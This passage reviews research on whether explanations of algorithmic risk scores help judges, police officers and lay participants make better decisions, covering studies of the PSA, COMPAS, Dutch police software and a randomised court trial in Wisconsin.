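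Lehmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) followed up on Varela's experiment in *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* and concluded that perceptions of risk depended on the level of the score and on the recipient's personality. If that holds for judges, the same sheet will alarm some of them more than others, and no standard wording will remove the difference.

It is still unclear whether this holds for judges. *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, a two-part study of testimony about violence risk, notes at the start that little is known about how best to inform legal decision-makers, but it too tested lay people. Judges see far more offenders than jurors do, and may have a better idea of how often offenders reoffend. But the judge who accepted the PSA's result at the ends of the scale, and looked into the factors only in the middle, was treating 1 and 6 much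 like the words "low" and "high".

Courts already choose between these formats, usually without testing them. The three bars in Eric Loomis's COMPAS report encouraged his judge to think in categories. Boone County prints "74% Likely Arrest-Free" beside a PSA score of 5, which means the same as a 26% chance of arrest but may well sound more reassuring. A court could print both figures along with the rate for all released defendants, so that a judge can see how far above average the risk at this score is. Palo Alto University similarly says that comparisons mean little unless the expert also explains how often the typical offender reoffends.

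### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

The wording of a risk report can't influence judges who never open it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which state courts had officially begun using early in the pandemic. The tool uses facts such as age and prior convictions to estimate the chance that someone will be reconvicted within three years of leaving prison. It was meant to help judges find people who could receive an alternative to prison. The judges mostly ignored it, and Pruss reports that the state sentencing commission's early data also showed no effect.

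The judges were rejecting a tool that gave them unusually little information. During years of public hearings, activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the commission to remove the most controversial parts, including the risk scores. The remaining tool only suggested that judges order "additional information", usually a report on the defendant's background, for anyone it rated as either low or high risk. A judge who received this suggestion learned neither the score nor the reason for it, and would have had to guess from the defendant's record whether the rating was low or high.

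The most common reason judges ignored the tool was that it didn't help. In many counties, the background report contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. In others, it already included a different risk assessment, so judges saw no need for a second one. Getting a report could also take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail eight more weeks for a computer program.

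Some judges had never found the recommendations. One didn't know whether to expect them in an email, a news blog or a winter weather alert. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's information campaign, but Pruss thinks this doesn't fully explain the problem. One judge was attending a virtual training session while being interviewed.

Most of the judges also worried about racial bias or about overlooking the individual defendant. Pruss treats these as secondary reasons, because even judges who called themselves cheerleaders for risk assessment dismissed this tool. Most judges wanted more data at sentencing, and over half wanted more meaningful information, such as which interventions have the best outcomes in cases involving drug use.

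Pruss developed the interview questions with a community organisation that campaigns against life sentences without parole, and she concludes that the case supports abolishing such tools. Her account of why judges ignored this one rests on what they told her about paperwork and delays, so readers can accept it even if they disagree with her conclusion. It's harder to say how judges would have responded to the original version. A visible score with its reasons might have got more attention, but it would also have given judges the information that critics feared they would use to punish people more harshly.

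### What police staff ask for

The closest evidence on police staff comes from interviews about other kinds of software. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. These employees wanted explanations to be usable and useful above all, and put less value on whether they were interpretable or understandable.

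The Dutch preference seems odd, because an explanation nobody understands can hardly be useful. One possible reason for it is that users of a text classifier can check its work directly. Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI* describes explanations from the Dutch police's AI laboratory that highlight the words or sentences behind a prediction. An officer can read the highlighted text and decide whether the document belongs in the category, without knowing anything about the model. A judge who reads that a pending charge raised a score can't check in the same way whether the defendant will miss a hearing, so the Dutch preference may not carry over to risk scores.

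The study was also not fully independent of the police. The Dutch police paid for part of it, and its lead author works for them while doing her doctoral research, according to Utrecht University's page *E. (Elize) Herrewijnen MSc*. There is no obvious reason this would favour usefulness over interpretability, but outsiders might have asked different questions.

British investigators had similar priorities. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed twelve of them about a planned system for sorting through large amounts of often distressing criminal material. The agency allowed no recordings, so the researchers worked from notes, from which they extracted 827 requirements. They could not publish those describing what the system would do because of the project's confidentiality rules.

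The investigators wanted the tool to be accurate, even if that made it somewhat slower, and in two of the interviews ease of use was the key quality. They wanted a short report of the tool's findings, with a few key elements they could review themselves, and didn't ask to see how the model worked. They also expected to make the final decision, and some were willing to explain their corrections so that the tool could be improved. One preferred a tool that showed when its findings were uncertain, and thought a confidence score beside the report might increase trust.

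Nowack and colleagues mention that a confidence score could be a number from 0 to 1 or a phrase from the "probability yardstick", a scale that runs from "remote chance" to "almost certain". Judging by the jurors who read about Mr. Donaldson, officers may react differently to the number and the phrase, even when they mean the same thing. In a risk tool, the confidence score could also be confused with the risk score, which already is a probability or stands for one. The difference between the two would need careful explanation.

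The investigators were also describing what they wanted from a system they hadn't yet used. People who ask for a summary and a confidence score may still misread both, as the second group of judges misread counterfactuals they had just explained correctly.

*A User-Centered Explainable AI Visualization Study for Enhancing Decision Making*, a student thesis written with the Dutch police's AI laboratory, examined something closer to a risk score. It tested a visual explanation on police decision-makers in public order and safety, whose software classified risks. They could say which characteristics had influenced the classification, but they did not entirely understand the explanation. They also said the tool made their decisions easier, but this self-assessment does not show whether the decisions were any better.

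### Consequences for the four views

These findings weaken the case for post-hoc explanations most, at least when judges are shown counterfactuals. The computer found the counterfactuals in the 2022 study by running the tool itself, so they were perfectly faithful to it. Better methods for explaining complex models would not have prevented the misreading. Zocholl and colleagues hold that officials need to understand AI better before such explanations can help them. One presentation is a weak test of that idea, but it may be about as much training as a busy court would provide.

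Rudin's case for readable models holds up better, though the evidence weakens it too. The judges were more interested in the facts about the defendant than in the score, and the PSA sheet lists the facts the score depends on. But the judge who couldn't see why a young person without a record had scored a 2 was using one of the simplest tools available. Publishing a formula doesn't ensure that its users have read it, so a court would have to print the points next to the facts. Nobody has tested whether judges would then read them correctly.

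Lawyers who want explanations that a defendant can challenge have little reason to give up on counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the score. A defence lawyer has good reason to ask for that, and the only judge who could imagine using a counterfactual pictured a hearing with lawyers present. But if the judge receives the same explanation sheet as the lawyer, the court must mark hypothetical facts so clearly that nobody can mistake them for the defendant's record.

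Critics who prefer results to explanations can cite the Pennsylvania judges, who asked for treatment outcomes and did not find an unexplained instruction useful. Finding out whether the PSA works in domestic violence cases also requires validation. But results are hard to present too, since the potential jurors hardly distinguished a 9.4% rearrest rate from a 31.2% one. Such figures may be more useful to the committee that chooses a tool and writes the release matrix than to a judge with a few minutes for each defendant.

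## Whether explanations improve police officers' decisions

Dutch police staff wanted usable explanations, but that does not show that explanations improve officers' decisions. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen describe an experiment on part of this question in *‘Just like I thought’*. In May 2021, four Dutch police departments sent an online survey to about 400 officers with street experience, and 124 completed enough of it to be included.

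Each officer read up to three short dispatch reports, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The suspects had fled, and the officer had to choose one of two places on a map to intercept them. A mock system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation matched or contradicted what officers would expect from experience, and whether it came with a one-sentence reason. In the robbery, the expected place was beside a motorway entrance, and the reason given was that robbers often flee by motorway. The reason given for the unexpected place was that choosing it would stop the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

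Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). These are the averages for the 294 completed cases:

| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Went against expectations | 4.73 (72 cases) | 4.98 (90 cases) |
| Matched expectations | 5.26 (56 cases) | 5.25 (76 cases) |

Officers trusted matching recommendations more, by 0.38 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Adding a reason raised trust by only 0.13 points, and the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the true effect could be zero. (The article prints these estimates with the opposite sign, but the averages show which way they run.)

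The interval excludes an average gain of more than 0.40 points, about a third of the standard deviation of officers' trust ratings. Even a gain of 0.40 points would hardly change what officers do. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but the fitted curve gives a 58% chance of following at a rating of 5 and 60% at 5.4. If the link is as steep as the data allow, the chance at 5.4 would be about 62%. Even this small increase assumes that trust causes officers to follow recommendations, but officers who had already decided to follow one may have reported more trust as a result.

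Giving a reason could have a larger effect than average when the recommendation is unexpected. A reason raised trust by 0.25 points when the recommendation went against expectations and made no difference when the recommendation matched them. The gap between these two effects was not significant, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.89. The experiment therefore leaves considerable uncertainty about the effect on officers who disagree with the system, who might need a reason most.

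Officers who got a matching recommendation without a reason trusted technology in general slightly more than the other groups did, which may have hidden a small benefit of reasons in the bottom row of the table. The researchers doubt this mattered much, and suggest that the recommendations themselves may have affected how officers answered the question about technology.

### Where the officers went

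Trust ratings don't show what officers decided, but Selten's (2021) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, also reports which places they chose. It includes a comparison group that saw the two places but no recommendation, which the later article leaves out.

Officers were no more likely to follow a recommendation that came with a reason than one that didn't. Recommendations that matched expectations led officers to choose the expected place more often than the comparison group did, but those that went against expectations generally made no significant difference.

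The stabbing was an exception. Only 8% of the comparison group chose the unexpected place, and significantly more officers chose it when the system recommended it without a reason. This looks like automation bias. In the stabbing and the robbery, officers seemed more willing to resist an unexpected recommendation when it came with a reason, as supporters of explanations would hope, but the differences were small and could easily be due to chance.

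Some scenarios did not work as planned. In the burglary scenario, the comparison group split evenly between the two places, so officers had no shared expectation for a recommendation to match. In the robbery scenario, officers did not rate recommendations with a reason as significantly more detailed than those without, so some may not have absorbed the reason. Selten kept inattentive participants because officers using a real system will sometimes be inattentive too. This is sensible for estimating the effect of providing explanations, but it may understate the effect on officers who read them.

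### When agreement is a good reason for trust

Officers trusted the system more when it agreed with them. The researchers conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, but a perfectly rational officer would also trust the system more in those cases.

Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the suspects will take the motorway, and knows that the system picks the right one of two places 70% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) If the system recommends the motorway, the chance that it is right is

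$$\frac{0.8\times0.7}{0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3}\approx 90\%.$$

If it recommends the other place, the chance that it is right is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.3}\approx 37\%.$$

This officer should trust a recommendation that matches their own belief far more than one that conflicts with it, and should go to the motorway whatever the system recommends. To show that officers' existing beliefs mislead them, researchers would have to find that the gap in trust between the two recommendations is bigger than the evidence justifies. They could not show this here, because the mock system had no track record and neither place was the right answer.

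For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether anyone's decision got better or worse. *'Just like I thought'* draws two practical lessons, that officers may catch a faulty system's mistakes and that a fair system may fail to change a prejudiced officer's mind. Both are plausible, but testing them requires recommendations that the researchers know to be right or wrong. The article's better evidence for the second is an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people were more likely to trust algorithmic advice that fitted their stereotypes.

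### A reason for either answer

No real model produced the recommendations, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, drawing on interviews with officers and on research into what makes an explanation clear to people without technical training. The result is therefore evidence about short, plausible reasons, not about SHAP, LIME or any other method of explaining a model.

In every scenario, the researchers wrote a reason for each place. In the burglary, the system could recommend one place because it was on the quickest route to Germany, or the other because burglars often flee along quiet roads. Since the system had a reason for either choice, an officer learned almost nothing from the reason about whether the recommendation was right. The best response is to give such a reason little weight, which is roughly what the officers did.

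A faithful explanation of a real model could be more useful. If it showed that the system had assumed the suspects were in a car, an officer who knew they had left on a scooter could reject the recommendation. The experiment did not test explanations of this kind, but it did test software that can produce a reasonable-sounding sentence for any output, which police may well encounter. It may be safer for officers to resist such sentences than to be persuaded by them. Selten cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice.

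### Choosing where to patrol

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, designed their experiment to have right answers. They recruited 12 Dutch officers who had retired in the past five years, because serving officers were hesitant to take part during the debate over the EU's AI Act. They also recruited 180 lay people who had never worked for the police.

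Each participant played eight rounds. In each one, they read investigation notes about an area, including an officer's diary and police intelligence, and chose a hotspot to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final choice. They had three minutes. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one.

Participants saw the assistant's choice with no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one, or both. The explanations gave the assistant's confidence, the percentage that each main factor contributed, a similar past case and the weather. The assistant and the interception system were both imaginary, so these percentages did not describe any real calculation.

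In real life, nobody could establish which hotspot was the right one without complete information about every area. The researchers therefore decided in advance when the assistant and the notes would be right:

| Rounds | Assistant's hotspot | Hotspot suggested by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Right | Right |
| 2 and 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 4, 7 and 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong |

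Someone who always followed the assistant would get four rounds right, and someone who always followed the notes would get five. The retired officers averaged four and the lay people three, so the lay people would have done better if they had always followed the assistant.

The researchers also set how trustworthy each source was in each round. The notes' trustworthiness depended partly on how long the officer had worked in the area, and the assistant's on how much location data it had. The notes were right in all four rounds in which they counted as highly trustworthy, but in only one of the other four. The assistant was right in two of the four rounds in which it counted as highly trustworthy, and in two of the other four.

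A careful participant could therefore score six by following the notes when they were trustworthy and the assistant otherwise. But judging how trustworthy the assistant was could not help anyone. If the explanations reflected the assistant's trustworthiness rating, they gave no guidance on which recommendations to follow, so it is not surprising that they didn't improve decisions.

| Outcome | Retired officers | Lay people |
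|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant, from −100 to 100 | 61 with text and visuals, 41 in the other groups | No significant difference |
| Perceived usefulness | No comparison reported | Higher with visuals, or with text and visuals, than with no explanation |
| Appropriate trust | No major differences | No significant difference |

The officers' higher trust with text and visuals is weak evidence. The study had twelve people in four groups, or about three per group, and Mehrotra and colleagues report only group averages, without a significance test. One officer in a comparison group thought that using AI in predictive policing was fundamentally wrong and had rated their trust in such systems 2 out of 10 beforehand. One such person can considerably lower the average of a group of three.

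The lay people's ratings of usefulness have a different problem. The analysis treated 180 people's ratings over eight rounds as 1,440 independent answers. It also reports an effect size of 0.2, which would mean that the type of explanation accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings. That does not fit the reported test statistic, $F(3,1436)=4.35$, which implies

$$\frac{3\times4.35}{3\times4.35+1436}\approx0.009,$$

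or less than 1%.

Even this small effect may not be real. If one person's ratings in different rounds have a correlation of $\rho$, the $F$ statistic should be divided by about $1+7\rho$. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce it to 2.56, just below the significance threshold of about 2.66 for 180 people. Somebody who likes an explanation in one round will probably like it in the next, so the true correlation is likely to be higher.

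This mistake does not explain why the researchers found no effect on appropriate trust, because treating repeated answers as independent makes an effect easier to find. But they planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Two of their four measures, agreement and switching, also do not account for whether the assistant was right.

The participants' comments help explain the scores. Half the officers wrote that they had worked out their own answer before looking at the assistant's. Twelve lay people wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they simply accepted the assistant's choice, so a bad explanation can lead to automation bias.

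People also drew different conclusions from similar facts. One retired officer found it useful to learn that a military unit was in the area, because the police would need to cooperate with it. A lay participant who read about military control near Assen decided that a police officer could not judge such an area, and left the choice to the assistant. What the officer learned would help with planning a patrol, but neither trust ratings nor the number of right answers would measure that benefit.

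### The analysts between the software and the patrol

In both experiments, officers dealt with the system directly, but at Dutch police stations the forecasts of the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) went first to analysts called intelligence officers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of these analysts. The researchers watched the work as it happened, so their findings don't depend on an invented scenario or on what people say they would do.

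The intelligence officers' job was to translate the software's predictions for police managers. At first they mostly passed the predictions on, but managers had little use for a bare list. The intelligence officers then learned more about police work, but they tried and failed to find out how the software reached its predictions. In the end they replaced its predictions with their own judgement, and their influence grew.

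The ethnographers attribute this to the opacity of machine learning. But CAS was a logistic regression with 47 predictive inputs at the time, so a specialist could have examined each weight. The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year. Some of the opacity may therefore have come from how the police organised the work, and a readable model would not have removed that part unless somebody explained the model to the analysts.

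Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman's *Hotspots and Blind Spots* describes how police officers increasingly believed that algorithmic decisions were superior and objective, even though the recommendations they received were largely the intelligence officers' own judgement. The police officers may have relied on a colleague's judgement, thinking it was the algorithm's.

An explanation of the software alone would have made this confusion worse. For example, CAS might flag four squares because of recent burglaries, and an analyst might send patrols to only one of them after a tip from a colleague. A feature attribution could accurately show why CAS flagged that square, but it would not explain why the patrols were sent there and not to the other three. The patrols would need to know which part of the recommendation came from the software and which from the analyst.

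Better explanations might have kept the analysts from setting the predictions aside, but the ethnography had no comparison station where analysts received explanations. It also did not measure whether the analysts' choices were worse than the software's. Analysts who knew the area may have improved on the software's predictions.

### What laboratory studies leave out

Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, who worked on the interception experiment, later wrote *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* with Merijn Bruijnes. The chapter discusses the limits of both general laboratory studies and studies that use a real police task. Its model of what influences an officer also includes personal characteristics, the task and the organisation.

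Both experiments leave out some of these influences. An officer chasing a suspect may have seconds to decide and a partner to consult, while survey participants sat alone at a screen. Experience with the tool may also matter. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long worked with highly reliable systems. Officers may question a new tool the first three times they see it but stop doing so after years of daily use.

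Whether an explanation has any effect can also depend on the police organisation, because an officer who has to follow a recommendation can do little with an explanation that reveals a mistake in it. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Meijer and colleagues' comparison of predictive policing in Amsterdam, where officers had room for their own judgement, and Berlin, where hierarchical control was stricter.

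People who favour explanations can fairly object that neither experiment tested a good one. The explanations did not come from a real model, participants used the system for only one session, and nobody gave them the training in spotting signs of error that the Europol authors recommend. The experiments therefore don't show that explanations can never help police officers, but supporters still need to produce evidence that better ones would.

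Mehrotra and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, "evaluative AI", an approach by the computer scientist Tim Miller in which software helps people test their own hypotheses. The interception experiment could easily be adapted to try it. The researchers had already written a reason for each place, but each officer saw at most one. If officers saw both, they could compare the case for the motorway with the case for the road into town, and use what they knew about the suspects to choose.

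The chapter is probably right that context matters, but this lets a supporter blame any disappointing result on the setting. The claim would be more convincing if it came with predictions about where explanations should help. Cross-checking, one of the uses hoped for in the chapter, takes time, so an analyst who can look up the burglary reports behind a forecast should benefit more from an explanation than a patrol officer who has to block a road within a minute. If an experiment gave both faithful explanations and the analyst gained no more than the patrol officer, that would count against the idea that explanations help more when people have time to cross-check.

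## Whether explanations improve decisions about defendants

A judge cannot check a prediction of reoffending the way an analyst can check a burglary forecast. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on decisions with AI advice, treats this difference as important. It argues that explanations rarely help people do better than both the tool and their own unaided judgement, and examines whether the explanation in each experiment let people verify the advice.

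Several experiments in that review concern reoffending or pretrial detention. Most of the work on these tasks dates from 2019 to 2023, and the participants were members of the public recruited online. Such experiments can show whether an explanation helps someone who knows only the recorded facts, but not what a judge would do.

### Guessing who reoffended

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, paid each of 300 people $4 to make 50 predictions. Half of them predicted whether defendants in the public COMPAS data had reoffended within two years, and the other half predicted people's incomes from census records. In each group, 50 people saw only the facts, 50 also saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The researchers trained the models themselves, and their reoffending model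 was right in about 69% of the cases that participants saw.

The explanation was an "anchor", a rule that fixes the model's prediction whatever the other facts are. For example, "under 25 with more than three prior offences" would be an anchor if the model predicted reoffending for everyone who fitted that description.

People who saw only the facts judged 63.7% of the defendants correctly. Showing a prediction, with or without an anchor, did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed the models more often when the models were right than when they were wrong, so they had some ability to spot the models' mistakes, but the anchors did not significantly improve it.

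The income model was right 84% of the time, and its predictions did help, with or without an anchor. Adding the anchor again brought no significant further improvement. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only the prediction, they would have wrongly concluded that explanations improve decisions.

They also say that a lack of statistical power does not account for their result. This is doubtful for the reoffending task. The accuracy of people who saw only the facts had a standard deviation of 9.24 percentage points. If the other groups varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 50 is

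$$9.24\times\sqrt{2/50}\approx 1.85\text{ points.}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the researchers needed it to be about 5.2 points, or 2.8 times the standard error. Copying the model every time would have raised accuracy by only about 5.5 points, so they would probably have missed the effect of an explanation that delivered half of that benefit.

An explanation could have had a larger effect if it had helped people do better than the model, but few people did. Of the 50 people who saw only the prediction of reoffending, 10 were more accurate than the model, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw an anchor. That difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

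Participants also learned after each case whether they had been right. Judges get no such feedback, and people who can learn from their mistakes may need an explanation less.

### Several explanations of the same score

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, compared more kinds of explanation. Each of their 559 participants read the profiles of 30 defendants from the COMPAS data and rated each one's chance of committing another crime from 0 to 10. One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw the score from a model that the researchers had built. The remaining four groups saw the score with an explanation:

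- a full list of the factors that raised or lowered the score, by Shapley values
- only the top factor in each direction
- three counterfactuals that could change any of the model's six inputs
- three counterfactuals that could change only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony

The researchers scored each prediction as $1-(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the rating as a probability (a 7 becomes 0.7) and $o$ is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster would average 1.

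| What people used | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.71 |
| Profile and score | 0.76 |
| With the full list of factors | 0.76 |
| With the top factors only | 0.75 |
| With counterfactuals on any input | 0.75 |
| With counterfactuals on three inputs | 0.74 |
| The model alone | 0.80 |
| Rating every defendant 5 | 0.75 |

The first figure follows from the others and the gains Ibrahim and colleagues report. The last is $1-0.5^2=0.75$, which a rating of 5 always gets.

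All the groups with a score did better than the group without one, but none of the explanations produced a significant improvement over the score alone. People who had both a score and an explanation did about as well as someone who rated every defendant 5 without reading anything (last row). The wording of the question may partly explain this result. Participants were asked about crimes before trial, while the COMPAS data usually record new offences over two years, so those who answered literally may have guessed too low.

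The explanations look more useful in cases where the model's score was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the counterfactuals on any input made significantly better predictions than people who saw only the score. Courts want explanations to do this, but people could also have earned the better marks just by moving their predictions towards the middle. Suppose the model rates a defendant 8. Someone who agrees gets a mark of 0.36 if the defendant does not reoffend and 0.96 if he does. Someone who moves to 5 gets 0.75 either way, which is a better mark when the model is wrong and a worse one when it is right.

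The group shown counterfactuals did no better overall than the group shown only the score, so worse decisions on correct scores probably cancelled out its better decisions on wrong ones. These counterfactuals may simply have made people trust the model less, whether or not the score was right.

Some participants did use the counterfactuals as researchers had hoped the eight American judges would. One lowered the rating if the defendant, like the 22-year-old in the earlier example, was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. Another noticed that the model would have given a lower score to a defendant with *more* juvenile charges and concluded that the model was "off base". Others ignored counterfactuals that involved extreme ages or very long records.

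These comments slightly support the idea that legal training made the judges misread their counterfactuals. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether anyone mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones, and their page looked different from the red boxes the judges saw.

### Race and the use of advice

A model that leaves out race can still lead to unequal treatment if people use its advice differently for different defendants. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this with online participants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who received the model's advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the model. They were also 36% more likely to raise the model's estimate for a black defendant than for a white one, and 22% less likely to lower it.

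In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen varied how they presented a model's advice. They trained the model on data from 47,141 released American defendants, about 30% of whom had missed court or been arrested again before trial. The model used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear. In one version, they explained its predictions by showing how much each input mattered.

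Almost every version of the advice made people's predictions more accurate. But participants could not tell how accurate the model was, or rely on it more when it performed better, in any version, and their use of it showed racial bias in every version. Ibrahim and colleagues, who used Green and Chen's method, report that explanations did not improve performance.

Four years later, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did the opposite, lowering the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.15 with only the score and 0.59 with the counterfactuals on any input. One participant assumed the algorithm contained some racism, so lowered its scores for black defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that public debate about biased algorithms may have changed how people respond to them.

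None of their explanations significantly narrowed the gap between black and white defendants in how often participants wrongly predicted reoffending. This is not surprising, because people cannot learn from a list of influential inputs whether a score is too high for black defendants. Without that information, people who want to correct for bias have to guess its direction and size.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which 48 participants made parole decisions with a visual display of the model's bias. Their decisions were significantly fairer than when they had the AI but no display, or no AI help. Their positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that were correct, also rose. But the display did not significantly reduce automation bias, and it made the software harder to use.

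The sample is small, so the improvements need confirmation, and the failure to find an effect on automation bias is weak evidence that there is none. Positive predictive value can also rise because people make fewer positive predictions, in which case they may miss more of the people they should have identified. Still, the display showed participants how the model treats different groups, which they could not have worked out from a defendant's file. Guo and colleagues' proof that explanations add no information for an ideal decision-maker applies only to explanations computed from facts the reader already has. If later studies confirm the result, it supports giving officials facts about the tool's errors.

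### Unfamiliar cases and people who know the subject

An explanation might help more with defendants who differ from those in a tool's training data. If developers train a model only on people aged 25 or over and a court then applies it to a 22-year-old, a person may notice what the model handles badly. Liu, Lai and Tan tested this idea on predicting reoffending and two other tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). They also built interactive explanations, which people could explore as well as read.

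Results in the experiments differed clearly depending on whether a case resembled the model's training data. Participants considered the interactive explanations more useful, but performance improved only to a limited degree, and the researchers think the explanations may have reinforced people's biases. This could happen because people can search an interactive explanation for parts that support what they already believe.

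Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, examined whether the effect of explanations depends on how much people know about the task. They asked 782 people to predict reoffending and 561 to predict which kind of tree grew in an area of forest. Each participant answered 32 questions twice, before and after seeing the model's prediction. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw one of four kinds: how important each feature was to the model in general, how much each feature contributed to this prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual.

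The explanations had very different effects on the two tasks. The follow-up article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, judges explanations by whether they help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain and trust it to the right degree. Many of the explanations did none of these things where people had little expertise. When people knew more, showing how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction worked better than the other kinds of explanation, even when the model was complex.

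This is the most encouraging laboratory result for judges, who know far more about defendants than online volunteers do. But the volunteers' expertise was only relative. In Wang and Yin's pilot, 83% of people said they already knew more about reoffending than about forests, which they could say while knowing little about either. The result also concerns trust and understanding, so researchers would still need to check whether judges who gained both made better decisions.

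None of these experiments used explanations written by a language model. A language model could turn a list of Shapley values into a fluent paragraph, which a busy judge might prefer to read, but it could also add a plausible reason that had no influence on the score. Researchers who test such explanations should therefore measure faithfulness as well as readers' decisions, and include some fluent but false explanations to see whether readers notice.

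### Testing the Loomis warnings

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings that Wisconsin judges receive with every COMPAS score. The 878 participants, American lay people with jury experience, considered 50 past cases with known outcomes.

The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend and their confidence in those estimates. They did not change bail decisions or help participants identify which defendants reoffended over the next two years. Simplifying the warnings' language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

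Engel and Grgić-Hlača then gave the warnings a better chance of working by telling participants how each case had turned out, paying them for correct answers and adding striking graphics. Participants followed the advice significantly less often, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth.

A stronger warning therefore made people rely less on the scores in the wrong cases. A general warning gives readers a reason to doubt every score but doesn't help them choose which ones to doubt. Judges might respond differently because they see the same warnings repeatedly. They could learn to apply the warnings more sensibly, or stop reading them.

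### A trial in a working court

Participants in laboratory experiments predict what defendants will do, but they don't have to decide what to do with them, as judges do. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that better predictions may not lead to better decisions, because governments must balance risk against other aims. A score, or an explanation that lists risk factors, might draw so much attention to risk that an official neglects the other aims.

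Only a trial in a real court can show the combined effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count the PSA trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 cases, as the first randomised one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) both analyse the trial. According to Raji and Liu, one judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases.

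In the even-numbered cases, the judge received the two six-point scores, the violence flag and a recommendation. A fixed local formula, similar in purpose to a release conditions matrix, combined the scores with other information to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a signed promise to return. The judge could ignore the recommendation. The judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond did not determine whether the defendant went free, since someone who can pay cash bail may still leave jail.

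The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases with the PSA. But the PSA did not significantly change how often the judge was harsh with people who would not have reoffended, or lenient with people who did reoffend. The same was true when the researchers analyzed the results separately by sex and by race.

The 70% figure measures only agreement. To find the PSA's influence, researchers have to compare that figure with how often the judge made the recommended decision without seeing the PSA.

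The result is also consistent with a small effect. Each group had about 945 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. The difference between two such rates has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A large effect is therefore unlikely, at least with this judge, but an improvement of two points remains possible, and a court might well care about that.

### What the trial implies about explanations

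The trial compared cases with the PSA to cases without it, so its null result does not show that explanations fail. A test of explanations would compare cases in which the judge saw the PSA alone to cases in which the judge saw it with an explanation. The judge may have made good and bad overrides that cancelled each other out, in which case an explanation that prevented only the bad ones would have improved the decisions.

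Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge's unaided decisions with what would have happened if the court had followed every PSA recommendation. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, this would have produced more errors about reoffending than the judge made, with more unnecessary cash bail. This comparison is harder to make than the main one, because the trial had no cases in which the PSA decided alone.

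If the finding is right, an explanation that only raised the judge's trust in the PSA would have made decisions worse. To improve decisions, it would have had to help the judge recognise which recommendations were too harsh. Some of the harshness may also have come from the local formula that turned the scores into recommendations. If so, explaining the scores alone would have left out that cause.

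A trial large enough to test this would be difficult to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change in an outcome that occurs 30% of the time, researchers would need

$$\frac{2\times0.3\times0.7\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.02^2}\approx 8{,}200$$

cases in each group, or more than 16,000 in total. Assigning judges rather than cases would increase the number further.

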